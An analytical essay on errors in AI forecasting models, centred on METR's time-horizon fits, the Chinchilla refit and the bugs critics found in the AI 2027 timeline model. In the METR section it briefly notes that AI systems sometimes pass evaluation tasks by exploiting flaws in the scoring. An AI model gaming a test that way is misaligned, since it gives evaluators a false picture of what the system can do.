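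An error in the starting level shifts every milestone by the same amount, while an error in the doubling time has a larger effect on more distant milestones. If the true doubling time is eight months instead of seven, month-long tasks arrive about seven months late, and tasks a thousand times longer arrive about seventeen months late. The choice of which past data to fit can matter more than either error. When METR fitted only the results from 2024 and 2025, its estimate for month-long tasks moved about two and a half years earlier. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives an 80% range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for systems that can do month-long tasks, and a date of early 2027 if the faster trend continues. The earlier date falls outside the range because the range doesn't include uncertainty about which trend will hold.

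### The case for carrying the audit findings over

The small groups who build models of AI risk and safety funding can make the same mistakes as anyone else who writes formulas. In their write-ups, they often thank reviewers for comments but seldom describe anyone checking every cell or line of code. They also have no accounts or sales figures that would reveal a wrong answer.

Many of them also work under the time pressure that spreadsheet developers complained of, and their forecasts can go out of date within months. Panko reprints estimates from a 1983 study of human reliability in which moderately high stress multiplies error rates on tasks requiring diagnosis and decisions by five for experienced people and by ten for novices. Those multipliers come from other kinds of work and nobody has tested them on forecasters, so they are better evidence that stress increases forecasters' errors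 than of how much it does.

Writing a program instead of a spreadsheet probably reduces errors a little. *How we plan to approach uncertainty*, a forum post by people who build cost-effectiveness models, points out that a mistyped variable name usually produces an error message, while a mistyped cell address may not. But in Panko's figures, the error rate per line of code is close to the rate per spreadsheet cell.

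Research code in economics and political science is a closer comparison for AI models than business spreadsheets are, since small teams write it to support a published claim. Ferman and Finamor cite a mass reproduction by Brodeur and colleagues (2024), who found coding errors in a quarter of recent studies from twelve leading journals. *REPRO-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can do such checks, adds that this figure excludes minor problems such as missing software packages, and that many of the faulty studies had several errors. These papers had passed peer review, which many AI forecasts never go through, but their error rate is still far below the 94% from the commercial spreadsheet audits.

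### The case against

Many AI models have only a few formulas. The summer course model has two, and even at a 5% error rate per formula, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 10%. A risk estimate that multiplies six probabilities needs only one formula. Someone can read a model like that in a few minutes, and if it is wrong, the fault is nearly always in the inputs or a missing step. This doesn't apply to the larger timeline programs, which have far more than ten formulas.

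Some models are also public, and critics with a reason to find fault do read them. The best example is in global health, where GiveWell publishes the spreadsheet behind its charity recommendations. In *A critical review of GiveWell's 2022 cost-effectiveness model*, Froolow, who builds such models for a pharmaceutical company, rebuilt most of the spreadsheet from scratch and found few errors. The two versions agreed to within 35% for every charity in the rebuild except the Against Malaria Foundation. Froolow attributed that gap to a serious mistake, because GiveWell had allowed for indirect deaths at another malaria charity but not at this one. GiveWell replied that none of Froolow's points was an error worth fixing, and Froolow accepted that the different treatment was legitimate because the two charities' figures came from different data sources.

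This shows that a published model can be sound, but GiveWell had been developing its model since at least 2012, with many people checking it. Few AI models have had nearly as much attention. AI research is also not always open. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed papers on scaling laws, the formulas that relate an AI system's performance to its size and training data. It reports that only 19 of 42 papers had analysis code available, and that papers often left out details needed to reproduce their results.

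Readers also miss problems when the code is open. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger recalls running the AI 2027 timeline program and distrusting its growth curve enough to set that curve's probability to about zero. The blogger still missed several other problems that a critic later described.

The more important objection is that guessed inputs may affect the result far more than a mistake in the arithmetic. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fits its success curves, which lowered the newest systems' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then tried other reasonable ways to fit the same data. For the top system at the time, the 50% horizon varied about 1.5-fold across these fits, and the 80% horizon about twofold. The choice of tasks often changes the horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

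If the slip and the uncertainty over tasks are independent, combining them widens a factor of 2 to about 2.1, which hardly matters to a reader of the forecast. But a tenfold mistake combined with the same uncertainty gives a factor of about 11, most of it from the mistake. Risk and cost-effectiveness models usually multiply their inputs, so such mistakes carry through to the result in full. Readers can also see when an author has guessed 20% and put in their own number, but a broken formula will still distort the result whatever number they choose.

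The error rates per formula probably apply to AI models too, because similar rates appear in so many kinds of work. The 94% figure does not, because it depends on file size and on what the auditors counted. A long AI model that nobody outside the team has checked very likely contains a mistake, though the business evidence suggests a fair chance that the mistake is harmless. In a model of five or ten lines, a reader's time is better spent on the inputs and on what the author left out than on checking the formulas.

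### Why critics' findings don't give a rate

A systematic audit of AI safety models would settle much of this, but nobody appears to have published one. There are only critiques of particular models, and an error rate can't be calculated from those.

Suppose there are forty such models and critics have reported serious errors in four. If the critics read only those four, the true share of models with serious errors could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. If they also read the other 36 closely and found nothing worth writing about, the share is nearer 10%. Critics rarely report that they read a model and found it sound, so nobody knows which case applies. They also tend to choose models that are famous or that already look wrong to them.

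Critics also put more effort into some models than others. The pseudonymous blogger titotal used spare time to write *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which discusses a single section of that forecast at great length. A model with no known errors may be one that nobody has examined so closely. Critics and authors also often disagree about what counts as an error, as Froolow and GiveWell did, so two people could count the errors in the same list of complaints and get different totals.

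Brodeur and colleagues could estimate how common errors are in economics and political science because they worked from a defined pool of journals and years. To do the same for AI, someone would have to list the quantitative models that funders and policy researchers use, draw a random sample, check each model in the same way and ask its authors about anything suspicious. Even a small sample would help. If ten out of twenty models had an error that changed the main result, the true share would probably lie between 27% and 73%.

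## Errors in the measurements that timeline models rest on

Timeline models take some of their inputs from other groups' statistical work, so an error in that work can make a forecast wrong even if the model's own code is correct. The best-known input is METR's series of time horizons. METR publishes its analysis code and results, and several people have redone the fits, so readers can compare one known mistake with the disagreements among reasonable analysts.

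### From test results to a time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR times paid professionals on the tasks and sets each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, successful times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

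An AI system then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that staff review suspicious runs, because a system can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

METR next fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

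METR writes this formula with logarithms, but the curve is the same. A program picks the h and β that best fit each AI system's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured horizon in March 2026, with an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. With the same h and a β of 1, the 80% horizon would have been three hours.

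### The penalty left in the fit

Until 3 March 2026, the program that fitted h and β scored each curve by multiplying its measure of fit by 10 and subtracting β². This penalty favoured flatter curves, when the score should have depended only on how well the curve matched the results. Statisticians often add such penalties deliberately to keep estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. METR decided that it had no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero, and called the penalty a mistake.

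The penalty inflated the 50% horizons of strong systems, tended to reduce those of weak systems, and generally reduced 80% horizons. A strong system passes most of the tasks, and the suite has none over 30 hours, so few results show where its curve should drop below 50%. The penalty flattened that curve, which moved the drop below 50% to longer tasks.

METR had been publishing time horizons for a year by then. METR doesn't say how the mistake was found. The penalty is still in the code, but the program now multiplies the measure of fit by 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty has no practical effect.

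### Choices that moved the result further

After the correction, METR tested other choices that a careful analyst might have made.

| Change | Effect on recent systems' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty | Up to 20% lower |
| Fitting a different curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Using only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, generally within 10% for others |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower |
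| Allowing for noise in human times | About 30% lower for leading systems, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Drawing a different set of tasks | Often a factor of two either way |

The mistake mattered less than most of the defensible choices. The choice of curve alone could distort the estimate more, because the standard curve is highly sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance in the altered data was better. In the real data, a few failures on trivial tasks make the whole curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

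METR also tested which curve best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The best curve used the same β for every AI system. METR's figures imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the standard curve's 12 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also found, in their own version of the test, that a shared β predicts better.

A few of the 228 tasks METR uses to measure time horizons can change a model's result by 40%. About 15% of the tasks are public, so an AI developer could have trained on them. Without those tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a handful of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

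The figures for how long tasks take humans are noisy too. By METR's estimate, 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be ones whose length was overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. METR gauged the effect by adding noise to the data, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise, which cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. The method is shaky, since adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

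METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results. It estimates this uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing its tasks at random and refitting the curve. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original work, wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

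The intervals are wide partly because few tasks are of the relevant length. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the leading systems made their progress in 2025. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Repeating attempts at the same task doesn't narrow the intervals much, because the result is usually the same. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a system either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one, whereas the standard model predicts about 60%.

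Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon. Using only private tasks and also adjusting for noise gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure. METR warns against relying on numbers like this and says that reasonable choices generally give results within its published intervals, but its central estimate is still probably too high.

Analysts disagree even about the direction of the error in 80% horizons. Most of METR's alternative curves give higher horizons than the standard estimates, in some cases twice as high. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another forum post, argues that the standard estimates are already about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. This is hard to reconcile with one of METR's checks, which follows the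 observed success rates without assuming a particular curve. Those rates average over hard and easy tasks, and METR's figures imply that the check gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, close to the standard result.

### Levels and growth rates

Kwa defends the series by arguing that the growth rate was always the important number and is much more robust than any single horizon. The tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so a twofold error in one system's horizon barely changes the trend. METR found the same doubling time, 196 days, with the old suite and the enlarged one, though it reused earlier results for the oldest systems rather than retesting them.

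ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this defence by carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but counting them is also defensible. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

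The penalty biased the growth rate because it raised the estimates for strong systems and tended to lower those for weak ones. The effect was probably small. Suppose the measured horizon doubled every four months for two years, and the last measurement was 25% too high, which a 20% cut would correct. The true doubling time would then be about 4.2 months, and a target five doublings beyond the last measurement would arrive after 22 or 23 months instead of 20. The choice of which years to fit has a much larger effect than the penalty did, and moved METR's own forecast by two and a half years.

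An error that grows with task length would be more serious. METR has timed people on few of the longest tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham noted that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler also worries that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, but testing that would require data METR has not released.

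Nguyen and Fithian's refit also shows that equal steps in the horizon don't always mean equal progress. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty rises with the time it takes a human, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. For some systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and when they plotted each system's underlying ability instead of its horizon, the points almost matched METR's original chart.

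### A scaling law that did not reproduce

A similar fault affected the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. It predicts a language model's error, L, from its size, N, and the amount of text used to train it, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The other five symbols are constants fitted to the results of training runs, and this β is unrelated to METR's. Developers use the law to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. Forecasters use laws of this kind to estimate how much models will improve with more computing power.

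Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best way to divide computing power between model size and training data. Only the third relied on fitting an equation for the model's loss. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce that third estimate. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed the data points from a published chart. The equation's published constants fitted those points badly and disagreed with the other two methods. The stated margins of error were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required more than 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

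When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the equation, β rose from 0.28 to about 0.37, and the result agreed with the other two methods. With the refitted value, ten times as much text removes 57% of the error that comes from limited data, up from 48% with the published value. Hoffmann's team traced the problem to a badly scaled quantity in the code, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best answer.

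The mistake did little harm to anyone who followed the paper's main advice, to increase model size and training text in equal proportion, because the first two methods supported it. But anyone who calculated with the published constants got a different answer. For Chinchilla's computing budget, the constants give several times as much training text per parameter as Chinchilla had. The inconsistency was visible in the paper for two years before anyone published a replication.

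This error mattered more than METR's, at least for people who used the equation, because it changed the recommendation. In both cases the written formula was as intended and the error was in how the software fitted it, so reading the write-up would not have exposed either mistake.

### AI systems outgrow the tasks

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, already described METR's larger suite as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best systems passed too many of the tasks for METR to measure them well. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian report that the series ended with that entry. A forecaster who wants a horizon for a later system has to extrapolate one or use another measure.

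Longer tasks would extend the chart, but not necessarily along the same line. Difficulty could level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply. Months-long projects also usually involve working with other people, but Kwa notes that none of METR's tasks includes back-and-forth with a human. It is therefore unclear what a three-year horizon would mean.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which need human judgment to score. In one, AI systems designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff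 found none of the designs useful. METR rates newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A rating like that is much harder to put into a timeline model than a number of hours. METR has also turned to companies' internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

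How well the horizons apply to ordinary work may matter more than any detail of the fit. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used a broader index of AI test scores to estimate METR-style 80% horizons for newer systems. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation or from how the companies choose and score tasks, and METR had warned that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so even if both horizons doubled every four months, AI would reach a given horizon on the companies' own work about 20 months later than on METR's tasks. Naam also argues that the gap is widening.

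## What an outside check of the AI 2027 timeline model found

Outsiders have examined one timeline model far more closely than the rest. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a story published online by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the story, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would first have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does the company's coding far faster and more cheaply than its best human coders. The model's program is only about 300 lines long. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique after reading the code and writing to the authors about it.

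The story's date was chosen before the timeline model existed, so no bug in the model can have produced it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland recalls that 2027 was Daniel Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI when the team began writing. The model came later, and the team changed little in response to it, because moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. Readers who saw a simulation peak around 2027 could still easily have taken that as independent support for the date.

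### Two routes to a superhuman coder

The first method, time horizon extension, starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. Lifland chose ten working years, or 20,000 hours, partly because real projects give less feedback than METR's tasks. Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Both put the current doubling time at 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's estimates of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months for the most recent models.

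The program picks the shape of future growth at random. In Lifland's version, there is a 45% chance that every doubling takes the same time (exponential growth), a 45% chance that each takes 10% less time than the one before (which the authors call superexponential growth), and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16.3 doublings. That is 73 months at a constant pace, or 37 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

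The program adds about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better systems in-house than the public can use. It then accounts for AI speeding up AI research. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast as human researchers could alone, and Jurkovic estimated 5.5 times. This multiplier starts at about 1.1 and rises as the simulation approaches a superhuman coder. In this model, half of all progress comes from better algorithms and half from computing power, which AI doesn't speed up.

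Lifland gave more weight to the second method, benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds the time needed to reach a horizon of a few weeks and the time needed to close further gaps, such as handling very large codebases or working from a vague description without tests. Lifland's median for the horizon step was 18 months, and his medians for the other gaps add up to about 24 months, before accounting for any help from AI.

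Lifland's median date was 2027 by the first method and 2028 by the second, and Jurkovic's was 2027 by both. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch used the second method with mostly larger gaps and got 2032. The ranges were wide, with Lifland's 80% range for the first method running from 2025 to 2039. His overall forecast, which also accounted for factors outside the models, was 2030.

### A curve that becomes infinite after 45 months

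Lifland and Jurkovic described the superexponential curve in one sentence and gave no equation, so titotal derived it. Call the starting horizon H0, the first doubling time T0, and the fraction by which each doubling shortens α. The doublings take T0, then T0(1 − α), then T0(1 − α)^2 and so on. The first n of them add up to

t = T0 × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

Solving this for n gives n = ln(1 − αt/T0) / ln(1 − α). After n doublings the horizon is H0 × 2^n, and putting in the value of n gives

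H(t) = H0(1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when α is 10%, so the horizon grows without limit as the bracket shrinks towards zero. The bracket reaches zero at t = T0/α, which with the median values is 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, or around the end of 2028. When titotal entered a date in 2030, the formula gave a complex number.

The two main curves stay close for the first year and then separate quickly. These figures leave out any help from AI:

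| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The starting horizon does not appear in T0/α. A Reddit user showed the effect by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The cut adds almost 36 doublings, which would take more than thirteen years under exponential growth at 4.5 months each. On the superexponential curve they take 44 months, and the climb from 15 minutes to ten working years then takes less than one more month. The median, however, moved from 2027 to 2035, presumably because the exponential runs took so much longer.

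The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed with titotal that this test showed something was wrong. The altered model gave a superhuman coder a 5.8% chance of arriving in 2025 even when AI could only manage 15-nanosecond tasks, a probability nobody would assign. But Mowshowitz thought the model broke because the user had started it outside the range where its assumptions were meant to apply. The argument that each doubling gets easier applies to long tasks, and Lifland likewise advised anyone who lowers the starting horizon to lower the probability of superexponential growth too.

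That fairly answers the nanosecond test, but the required horizon has the same problem. Lifland's 80% range for it ran from one month to 1,200 years. Raising the requirement from ten years to 1,200 years delays the superhuman coder by 31 months on the exponential curve, but by only four months on the superexponential curve. Nearly half of the runs use the superexponential curve, and in those runs one of the most uncertain inputs has little effect on the forecast at the upper end of its range.

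Titotal also objected that α was fixed at 10% in every run, with no uncertainty and no explanation. By the formula above, an α of 5% would move the ten-year horizon from 37 months to 51, and 15% would move it to 28. Lifland has since said he set the value crudely because it seemed "roughly reasonable". But when he let α vary in a May 2025 update, the median moved by only one month in each method. So fixing α probably made the range of dates too narrow but had little effect on the central date.

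### Reasons for expecting the curve to bend

One of the original arguments for superexponential growth got the direction of an effect wrong. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted that companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished model, reportedly seven months for GPT-4 compared with about one for more recent systems. They took this as a sign that growth was speeding up. But if older models were finished long before their release, the gaps between models were longer than the release dates suggest, so recent progress was slower than it looks. Lifland and Jurkovic accepted this and marked the argument as mistaken.

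A second argument is that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal doubted this, especially for AI systems that learn from examples, because tutorials for short tasks are plentiful, while a year-long job takes years of experience. Zvi thought the argument was clearly right for people who have mastered the basics, since someone who can sustain a project for a year has solved most of the difficulties of sustaining it for ten.

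The AI Futures Project now argues for superexponential growth mainly from the possibility of an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length. Its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, says that such an AI would have an infinite time horizon, because METR defines the length of a task by how long people take. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. The project concedes that its thinking on this was underdeveloped in April, but says it should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance. In the project's newer model, Lifland gives it about 90%.

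The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend or how sharply, and past data do little to settle either question. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both matched about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal then drew six futures defensible from the same data, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere between 2026 and never. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited the group's own blog. On the podcast, the host asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately place the infinite point in 2045. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until forecasters can agree on which trend to extend and how.

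### The bug that a backcast exposed

Titotal ran the formula for AI's help with research backwards to see whether it reproduced the known past, a test called a backcast. The formula implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. In the same write-up, Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

A coding error caused the problem that titotal blamed on a badly chosen equation. The program was meant to increase the gain from AI, which is the multiplier minus one, by a constant factor for each unit of progress. As the multiplier goes from 1.1 to 8.5, the gain rises from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through that progress, the gain should be 0.1 × √75, or about 0.87, for a multiplier of 1.87. The program instead applied a constant factor to the multiplier itself, which gave 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1), or 3.06. Since algorithms make up half of progress, the program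 had AI as a whole improving at twice its 2024 rate at that point, instead of 1.4 times.

Running the formulas backwards in time shows the difference. In the intended version, the gain shrinks towards zero and the multiplier approaches 1, the speed of human researchers without AI. In the faulty version, the multiplier shrinks towards zero, which would mean that past researchers worked at a fraction of ordinary human speed.

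With Lifland's median values, a superexponential run needs about 41 months of progress at the 2024 rate. That progress takes about 21 months under the faulty formula and about 27 under the intended one. For an exponential run, the two formulas differ by about ten months. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error's overall effect on the median is about nine months.

This was an implementation error, but someone comparing the code with the write-up could easily have missed it. The write-up described a rate of progress that rises exponentially from its starting value to its final value, which fits the faulty code at least as well as the intended formula. The result wouldn't have raised suspicion either, since a date of 2027 or 2028 agreed with the story. The backcast revealed the error because it produced a number that the modelers had already estimated separately.

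The AI Futures Project had not tested the model against past data before publishing. With the bug fixed, it found that the model's estimates of past speed-ups looked much better. The superexponential curve also fitted past time horizons much better, which the group attributed to luck, while the exponential curve fitted them worse. The group warns against relying too heavily on such tests, because METR's trend is noisy and combines three sets of tasks. Zvi accepted titotal's objection as technically correct, but pointed out that AI could have helped researchers very little until 2025 and a great deal soon afterwards, once it could work unsupervised. The model could not represent such a threshold.

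### Results that the program never used

In the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and projected that AI would match the best humans during 2026. Titotal could not find this calculation in the simulation code. The program instead draws the date from a range each forecaster entered: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Lifland told titotal that the fitted curve had informed these ranges.

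Titotal at first called this a falsehood, believing that the write-up never listed the typed-in dates. They were in a table in the section on RE-Bench, and titotal corrected the critique and apologised for using the word. The remaining problem is a reporting error, because a reader would naturally have assumed that the fitted curve fed into the simulation. Lifland agreed to make the text clearer. Adjusting a fit by judgment is legitimate, and the forecasters had a reason to expect slower progress, since METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025.

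The fit also depended on a guess about the highest possible score, because data from the rising part of an S-curve give little information about where it will level off. AI 2027 used 2.0 and reported that changing this didn't affect the forecast much, but the values it tried were mostly between 1.75 and 2.25, all above 1.5, the score whose date it was forecasting. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach that score. Titotal's own unrestricted fit levelled off close to the current best score of about 0.6, which is hardly believable, since a tenth of the human attempts had scored above 1.2. Zvi dismissed the dispute over the ceiling as a nitpick, because any ceiling well above the best humans gives much the same date.

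Zvi was more worried about the required horizons. Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates differed by a factor of about 80 in the first method, but in the second they entered identical ranges for the horizon that AI must reach before it closes the remaining gaps. The write-up describes this second horizon as only an intermediate step, but doesn't explain why two people with such different views of the goal should choose the same range for that step.

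A graph published with the story was a clearer reporting error. It showed time horizons rising steeply towards a superhuman coder in early 2027, and its caption stated that each doubling gets 15% easier, although the model used 10%. The graph put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out METR's two oldest data points, which would have made the fit look worse. The simulation had not produced the curve, which Lifland confirmed was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. Scott Alexander, who wrote the final text of the story, nevertheless called a version of the graph "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo posted a new AI system's result as consistent with it.

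After titotal complained, Lifland plotted simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that the published curve did not represent them. The error did not change the forecast date, but it did affect how people judged the forecast. A new result that falls on the published curve is weak evidence for the model, because the model's own runs look different.

Titotal said little about the sizes of the gaps in the second method, considering them outside a physicist's expertise. Lifland and Jurkovic described a mistake in one of these estimates in a later note. Lifland had estimated that a capable AI coder would take 6.9 months to become cheap and fast enough, but he should have considered speed and the number of copies a company could run, not cost and speed. Correct reasoning would have given about nine months from one set of data and almost two years from another. Checking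 the code would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in an input.

### The authors' defence

The AI Futures Project thanked titotal, paid $500 for the errors found, and rejected most of the critique. It argues that everyone has to rely on some view of AI timelines. Someone who goes to law school, for example, makes a large sacrifice now for benefits over a whole career, and ignoring advanced AI as too speculative means assuming it is far away. The group agrees with titotal's advice to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, but says the advice is hard to apply without probabilities. Spreading the arrival date evenly over the next thousand years and giving some weight to the short timelines of AI companies' own staff are both forms of extreme uncertainty, but they call for very different plans.

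On this view, a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone. The group compares its work to the war games that armies run about Taiwan, which can't predict a war but leave the players less surprised by one. Publishing the model showed readers where the dates came from and let critics such as titotal find the mistakes. The group never asked anyone to trust the output completely. Lifland's own forecast of 2030 was later than the median of either of his models, partly because he expected errors he didn't know about.

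In its reply, the group reports that fixing every problem titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised, and making a few smaller changes of its own, moved Lifland's median in the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group calls this change substantial but considers the remaining probability substantial too.

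Both descriptions are accurate. Correcting the model didn't change whether 2027 looked like a serious possibility, but anyone relying on the original probability was using a figure almost twice as high as it should have been.

Zvi mostly sided with the authors. He wrote that the criticisms affected the dates and probabilities but did not overturn the fundamental findings. He thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics. He would still have added more uncertainty throughout the model and used the long series of gaps only as a guide to intuition. *The practical value of flawed models* takes a similar position, praising titotal's technical work but finding the wider conclusions overconfident.

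Titotal's strongest reply to this defence is that people were basing life decisions on the model and that its graphs and simulations made it look better founded than it was. This reply has some force, because the forecasters themselves added a disclaimer in December 2025 saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

### Where five more years came from

At the end of December 2025 the group released its replacement, the AI Futures Model. With Lifland's median values, the old time horizon method gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference from the superexponential date, since the new model's median also assumes superexponential growth:

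| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizons grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years | New data |
| Other parameter estimates | About 0.4 years | Mostly judgment |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | About 2 years | Partly error, partly judgment |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year | Judgment |
| Computing power for experiments now included | About 1 year | Missing input |

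The two years in the third row come from two sources. One is a structural error, the unnoticed assumption that software progress doesn't get harder. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software improved twice as fast for as long as the help lasted. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work.

A simplified example shows roughly how large the mistake is. Suppose that each doubling of all the research ever done brings the same improvement in software, and that without AI this total doubles every year. If AI then permanently doubles the rate of research, the old assumption gives ten years' worth of progress in five years. If gains get harder to find, five years bring slightly less than six years' worth, because the extra research adds slightly less than one doubling to the total.

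The other source is the speed-up, which is smaller in the new model at every stage before the superhuman coder. The bug explains half of that difference. The other half is a change of judgment, because the formula the group had intended to use was more optimistic than the one it uses now. The group doesn't say how much of the two years comes from diminishing returns and how much from smaller speed-ups. If the effects simply add up, error accounts for between one and two of those years.

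The old model treated labour as the only thing that improves software, although researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Leaving that out could be counted as another error or as a deliberate simplification. By the group's present view, it made the date about a year too early. Counting it as a structural error brings the total from such errors to between two and three years of the five-year difference. Measured from the old exponential date, that difference is only three and a quarter years.

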